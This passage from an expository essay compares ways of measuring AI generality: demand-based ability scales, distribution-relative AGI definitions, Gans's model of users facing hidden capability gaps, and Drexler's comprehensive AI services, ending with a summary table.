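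Written instructions describe every level and give examples, so people can rate a task themselves. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. In a sample they checked, its ratings closely matched those that five people had agreed on, on all 18 scales.

A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, when no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the percentage to below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3. The estimate also uses only that model's results, whereas adding or removing models can change a general factor.

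The profile can show why a system fails a task as well as record that it failed. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We would expect the system to fail because its second ability is too low, and its high ability on the third scale would not help. The mean of the four abilities would not show which one was too low.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the 18 ratings, together with a measure of how easy the answer is to guess, could predict which questions a model would get right. They compared this method with one that used a numerical summary of the words in each question, and with a language model they trained to make the same predictions. The table gives averages for 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

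| Predictor | Discrimination, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Discrimination, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.810 | 0.022 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.740 | 0.047 |
| Specially trained language model | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.788 | 0.075 |

Discrimination is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does using the model's average score as the prediction, since that assigns the same probability to every question. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates.

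On familiar tasks, the demand ratings discriminated as well as the specially trained language model, and their probabilities were more accurate. When Zhou and colleagues held back whole benchmarks to test predictions on new tasks, discrimination fell to 0.75 for the demand ratings and much further for the other methods. Once the ratings existed, training a predictor for one model took four seconds, compared with 300 hours for the specially trained language model.

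These results are good evidence that the scales measure something that carries over from one task to another. The evidence is weaker for the strongest systems. The newest OpenAI model in the study was o1, and the study had too few very hard questions to test it fully. To fit their curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model would fail completely at level 20, and gave this assumption half the weight. Some of the strongest models have estimated abilities above 5, which must depend partly on that assumption.

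Small changes to familiar questions may also be a problem for demand ratings. A riddle makes similar demands on reasoning and knowledge with or without its trick. The ratings would therefore predict Claude's failures on the version without the trick only if the rater judged it much more unusual than the original.

The 18 abilities do not rank every pair of systems either. Models that reasoned at length were better at logic and mathematics, but knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. A small reasoning model can therefore be better at mathematics than a large ordinary model that knows more. A chess engine can't be measured on these scales because it can't read the questions.

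### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

Someone choosing a system for a particular purpose may only need to know how it performs on the tasks that purpose involves. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each one arises, how to score performance, and the time, computing power and other resources available. The same system can then count as an AGI under one specification but not another.

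Majumdar defines AGI by nine conditions relative to these choices. The most basic one, breadth, requires the system to reach a threshold θ on nearly all tasks:

P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

P is the probability for a task drawn at random from the stated distribution, and δ is the allowed share of failures. The other conditions concern adapting to a task, transferring what one has learned, combining skills, withstanding changes, pursuing goals, using tools, judging one's own chances of success and obeying constraints.

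A chess engine could satisfy the breadth condition if the distribution contained only chess. It would fail the learning conditions, but a program that learned well within chess might pass some of those too. The definition therefore excludes narrow systems only if the chosen tasks are varied.

One theorem connects this approach with the strict floor. If there are finitely many tasks and anyone may choose their distribution, a system's lowest possible average is its score on its worst task, because someone could put all the weight there. A guarantee that holds for every distribution is therefore a guarantee about the strict floor. This is why a broad system with a single serious gap can't count as general under every distribution of tasks.

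Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make a system lose its status as an AGI. The proof mixes in a task that the system fails. If *f* is the share of tasks it failed before, and the new task makes up a share η of the new distribution, the total share of failures is

(1 − η)*f* + η.

Suppose the definition allows 5% failures. A system that fails 4% of the original tasks loses its status once the new task makes up just over 1% of the total, while one that fails none of them keeps its status until the new task makes up more than 5%. So a tiny change in the tasks changes a system's status only if the system was already near the limit.

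According to another theorem, a system can't be robust if a permitted change to the tasks makes it do noticeably worse on any positive share of them. This is true only if the definition of robustness allows no exceptions. If the definition allows exceptions on up to 5% of the tasks, a system that gets worse on 1% of them still counts as robust.

Majumdar's result about carrying over learning concerns the expected gap between an agent's average score on *n* practice tasks and its average on new tasks from the same distribution. If scores run from 0 to 1, the size of this gap is at most

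√(2I / n),

where I measures how much information the trained agent carries about its practice tasks. With I equal to 2, the limit is 0.2 for 100 tasks and 0.02 for 10,000. Majumdar concludes that when I is small, good practice scores are unreliable evidence of broad ability. But the formula implies the reverse, since a smaller I makes the practice score a *better* guide to performance on new tasks.

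Finally, Majumdar argues that no program can decide correctly, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. The argument uses Rice's theorem, by which no program can correctly decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about their behaviour. From this Majumdar infers that a system can't improve itself by a method that depends on such a test. However, despite the theorem, a tester could still test a particular agent by running it on a finite list of tasks with a fixed time limit.

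The main point holds despite these objections, because any claim about average performance depends on which tasks count and how much each counts. But this doesn't make every choice of tasks and weights equally good. We can rank an adult above a chess engine in general capability without agreeing on exact weights.

### Users who cannot see the gaps

A user also needs to know which tasks a system can do, since a good average is little help if the user can't tell where the system fails. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) compares a system's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks it can do reliably, and the planks between them sag more when the pylons are further apart.

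Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the journey on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span they experience is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

A user who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure, but should refuse to cross it. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

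In the mathematical version, tasks lie along a line, and the system knows the answers at randomly scattered points with an average density of λ. The correct answer changes along the line like a random walk, and the system makes the best possible estimate between the points it knows. The average gap between these points is 1/λ, but a user's random task falls in a gap with an average length of 2/λ. The average squared error within a gap is one-sixth of its length, so the user's expected squared error is 1/(3λ), twice the error for a gap of average length.

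Gans supposes that using the system is worth 1 − error/*q*, where *q* is the largest error at which its answer is still worth having. A user who can't see where the system is reliable should adopt it only if

*q* ≥ 1/(3λ).

With a density of 2, the expected error is about 0.17, so a user with a *q* of 0.15 should refuse. Calculating from the average gap would give an error of about 0.08, which would wrongly favor adoption.

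A user who could see the expected error for each task would rely on the system only where the error was below *q*, so the system would always have some value. When *q* is exactly 1/(3λ), a user who relies on it for everything gains nothing on average, while one who can see the errors gains about a third of what a perfect system would provide. Narrow peaks are thus useful to people who can find them, and predictions like those of Zhou and colleagues can help by estimating the chance of success before anyone relies on the answer.

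In Gans's model, a larger system has more known points, so all its gaps shrink, but long gaps stay long relative to the average. This may help explain why surprising failures persist while average scores improve. The pattern assumes that the new points also fall at random, but developers can work on known weaknesses instead. Gemini's progress on the altered riddles shows that such gaps can shrink quickly.

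Gans also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about common topics, and training data cover those topics best, their tasks will fall in long gaps less often than the model predicts. The model is theoretical, and finding out how large the effect is would require records of real use.

### Many narrow services

All these descriptions apply to a single system, but general capability could also belong to a group of systems. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some would develop new services when people needed them. Together they could cover nearly every task, even if none was generally intelligent or pursued long-term goals of its own.

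In this model, a system that excels at one narrow task is useful as part of a group. A group made up of the chess engine and a system that finds its way across a city as well as an adult can match or beat the adult at both tasks, so the group dominates the adult even though the engine alone does not.

The group also needs a way to give each task to the right member. Suppose the engine solves 99% of the chess problems it receives, but the group sends it only 90% of them and fails at the rest. The group then solves about 89%. With thousands of services, choosing among them and combining their results could require broad understanding, so Drexler's model may still need general intelligence to coordinate the services.

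AI agents in 2026 combine tools in a way that partly fits Drexler's model. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares how leading companies use the term. OpenAI's definition emphasises completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasises that a language model directs its own process and tool use. The tools may be narrow, but one broad language model decides when to use them, whereas Drexler's model doesn't require any single system to be broad.

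Lassiter and Bent describe a "Tool Dexterity Index" for measuring this coordination. It gives an agent 1 point for each best use of a tool, −1 for each misuse and −0.5 for each time it ignores a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with seven best uses, one misuse and two ignored tools would score (7 − 1 − 1) / 10, or 0.5. The index could show that an agent chooses badly among excellent tools, but not how many kinds of task those tools cover.

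The services model also makes it harder to say which system we are describing. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around it, and Morris and colleagues note that tools can substantially change both human and AI performance. A language model that can call a chess engine is superhuman at chess if we count the engine as part of the system. Goldfeder and colleagues could call the combination two specialists, and Chen and colleagues could call it one general system, while agreeing on everything it can do.

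A group of services need not have the same goals as a single agent with the same abilities. Each of Drexler's services could be good at finding means to its own bounded goal, while people chose the goals and decided whether they were worth pursuing. General competence would then not require any one machine to reflect on its goals. An agent that plans a long project and chooses its own tools is less like a service, because it has to consider a wide range of facts and often sets intermediate goals for itself. Whether an arrangement of AI systems resembles a set of services or a single agent depends on who chooses and evaluates the goals and on how narrow the parts are.

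### Which question each description answers

The descriptions answer different questions, so a system can do well on one and badly on another.

| Description | Question it answers | Effect of a narrow peak |
|---|---|---|
| Jaggedness index | How unevenly does the system compare with people across tasks? | Raises the index, but clipping hides the peak's full height |
| Floor, as in *Levels of AGI* | What level does the system reach on all or most tasks? | None |
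| Generality metric | Does the system succeed at nearly everything up to some difficulty? | Adds capability but reduces generality |
| Ability scales | Which demands can the system meet, and will it succeed at this task? | Helps only with tasks that need that ability |
| Distribution-relative generality | Is the system good enough at the tasks that arise here? | Depends on how often the task arises |
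| Gans's model | Should a user rely on the system without knowing where it fails? | Valuable if the user can find it |
| Drexler's services | Can a group of systems together do what no member can do alone? | Adds to what the group can do, if tasks reach the right member |
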